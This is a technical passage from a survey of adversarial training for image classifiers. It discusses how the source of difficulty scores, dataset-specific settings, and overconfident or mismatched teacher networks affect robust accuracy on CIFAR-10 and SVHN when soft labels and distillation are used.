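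A poor source of labels can also cut the benefit by about half. When Lee and colleagues took difficulty scores from an ordinary network instead of the one in adversarial training, the gain on CIFAR-10 with PGD training fell from 2.23 to 1.1 points. Images that are easy without an attack may be hard with one. For a network trained with MART, using its own scores raised robust accuracy by 0.65 points, while using scores from a TRADES network raised it by 1.0. Lee and colleagues suspect that MART's emphasis on low-confidence images distorts its own measure of difficulty.

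Settings that suit one dataset may not help on another. On SVHN, Dong and colleagues combined soft labels with weight averaging and an additional ordinary network. This raised the best robust accuracy from 47.83% to 47.88% with fixed settings and to 50.58% with tuned settings. On CIFAR-10, the same combination reached about 50% with both fixed and tuned settings. Wu and colleagues also found that the best temperature and mixing ratio depend on the dataset, and they chose both by hand.

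An overconfident first network, or "teacher", undermines the method more directly. Suppose it has memorised a hard image and gives the assigned class 99%. With T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, the new label still gives that class 93%, so the second network has to memorise the image too. The teacher should therefore be a checkpoint saved before memorisation begins. Ordinary networks also make poor teachers, because their labels are hardly softer than one-hot labels.

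A larger and more robust teacher is not necessarily a better one. By Lee and Chung's counts, at least 3,658 of the CIFAR-10 images that are unlearnable for a ResNet-18 at 8/255 are not unlearnable for a WRN-34-10. If such a teacher labels these images with high confidence, whether it learned or memorised them, a ResNet-18 student must fit targets nearly as demanding as one-hot labels on images it can only memorise.

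The attack adds another mismatch because perturbations transfer poorly from student to teacher, a problem that *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* addresses. Dong and colleagues' tuning procedure has a version of this problem even though both networks have the same architecture. It chooses T and λ on images perturbed to mislead the first network, but the second network trains on images perturbed to mislead the second. The first network will probably classify those training images more easily and give them more confident labels than the tuning allowed for. Tuning on held-out images perturbed to mislead a partly trained second network would remove the mismatch with little extra computation.
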